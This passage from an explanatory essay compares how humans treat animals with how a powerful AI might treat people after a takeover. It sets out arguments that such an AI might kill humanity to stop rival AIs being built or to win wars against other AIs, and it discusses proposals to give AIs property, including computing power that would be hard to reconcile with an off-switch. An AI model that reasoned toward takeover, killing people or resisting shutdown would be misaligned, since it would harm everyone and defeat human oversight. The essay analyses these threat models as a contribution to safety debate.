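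The reader's reply also gives an example of how slight concern might fail. Imagine an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. It would give up to 8 million stars to save 8 billion people. But the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a civilisation from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies. With 100 billion stars in each, even a trillionth of the total is 2 billion stars, so this AI would let everyone die rather than give up that share. If each extra star mattered less to it than the last, as extra money does to most people, the same concern could be enough. The dispute therefore depends on both whether an AI would care about people and how it would value its last billionth of resources.

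### Humans could build a rival

Wolves kill sheep but can't create a rival to humans, whereas people who had just built one superior AI might build another. Soares thinks the first AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them all forever. A commenter on his post replied that several AI guards for each person would use very little of the AI's total resources.

The screwworm example partly supports both sides. People settled for holding the fly back at Panama until the barrier failed, and the fly's return strengthened the case for wiping out the species. An AI might similarly settle for guarding people until someone got past the guards, and then see a stronger case for eliminating them.

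Christiano thinks the threat from humans would hardly matter to a very powerful AI but could matter a lot to a weaker one, which might need to kill people to win. The most dangerous time could then be when an AI was just strong enough to take over. Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people, even if later industrial growth did not kill everyone.

### Property, law and votes

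Animals depend on humans to write and enforce the laws that protect them. People already own land and companies, and they can go to court and, in democracies, vote. AIs might respect these institutions if they relied on them too. If one AI could seize people's shares whenever it liked, other AIs would have reason to worry about their own.

But a legal system can protect one group's property while taking another's. By the 1830s the Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper, farms and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The US Army still drove most of the Cherokee out in 1838, and thousands died. Being able to talk, trade and sue did not protect them from people who wanted their land.

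In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law makes conflict between humans and AIs more likely because it gives AIs nothing to lose. They describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. The table shows an example with made-up yearly payoffs, with the humans' payoff listed first.

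| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AIs could then both profit from many small trades. If peace were worth 3 to each side and a successful attack 4, trade that added 2 to the value of peace would make it worth more than attacking. The two sides would still need some trust, because a side that expected an attack would attack first. Peace would also lose its extra value once people had nothing to sell, because that value comes from trade and not from the rights themselves.

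Some experts worry that legal rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights law already balances rights against other interests, and that a shutdown procedure could be at least as safe with AI rights as without them. *Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give an AI inalienable ownership of the computing power it needs to exist, which seems harder to combine with an off-switch. The proposal also leaves open how the law should count an AI that can copy itself, which would matter a great deal if AIs could vote.

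### One keeper or many competitors

Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Suppose two AIs each double their factories every month. If one waits a month to keep the Earth livable, it ends up with a third of the factories instead of half. An AI with no rivals might lose less than a billionth of what it would eventually own by waiting as long. Competition could therefore put an AI that spares people at a disadvantage, much as it made cage-free farming expensive for farmers who cared about their hens.

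Soares doubts that such contests would last long, because he expects a single AI to win quickly. People would then depend on its motives, as a pet depends on its owner. In Christiano's version, even if most AIs had kind motives, it might make little difference.

Competing AIs might agree on a rule that bound all of them, as European Union countries did when they banned conventional cages. *Against Coercion* argues that superior AIs could enforce such a rule because they would think as fast as any AI that broke it. Human inspectors might be too slow. But the AIs would also have to want the rule to cover humans, and for most of its history trade law has protected traders rather than livestock.

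### Which animal findings survive

Findings about food and cuteness depend on the stronger party being human, so they are a much weaker guide to living beside AI than findings about costs, substitutes and competition.

| Difference | What it weakens | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| People can talk to AI | The comparison with ants, which nobody can ask to leave | Substitutes can end a useful animal's job, as tractors did for horses |
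| People train AI | The idea that the weaker party can't shape the stronger one | Selection can have harmful side effects, as in bulldogs |
| AI has no appetite for meat | The comparison with farmed chickens | Indifference can wipe out a species, as with the locust |
| AI has no evolved tenderness | The hope that appeal will protect people, as it protects pets | Affection doesn't guarantee freedom or good health |
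| People may be cheap to spare | The finding that slight concern fails to protect wildlife | People may refuse even cheap precautions, as shrimpers did with turtle excluders |
| People could build a rival AI | The hope that an AI would ignore people, as humans ignore most deep-sea animals | Animals that interfere get killed when few others defend them |
| People have property and laws | The comparison with animals that can't own anything or sue | Protection weakens when those who bear its cost gain influence, as with European wolves |
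| There may be many AIs | The comparison with a pet and its one owner | Competition can defeat kindness unless a rule binds everyone, as with hens |
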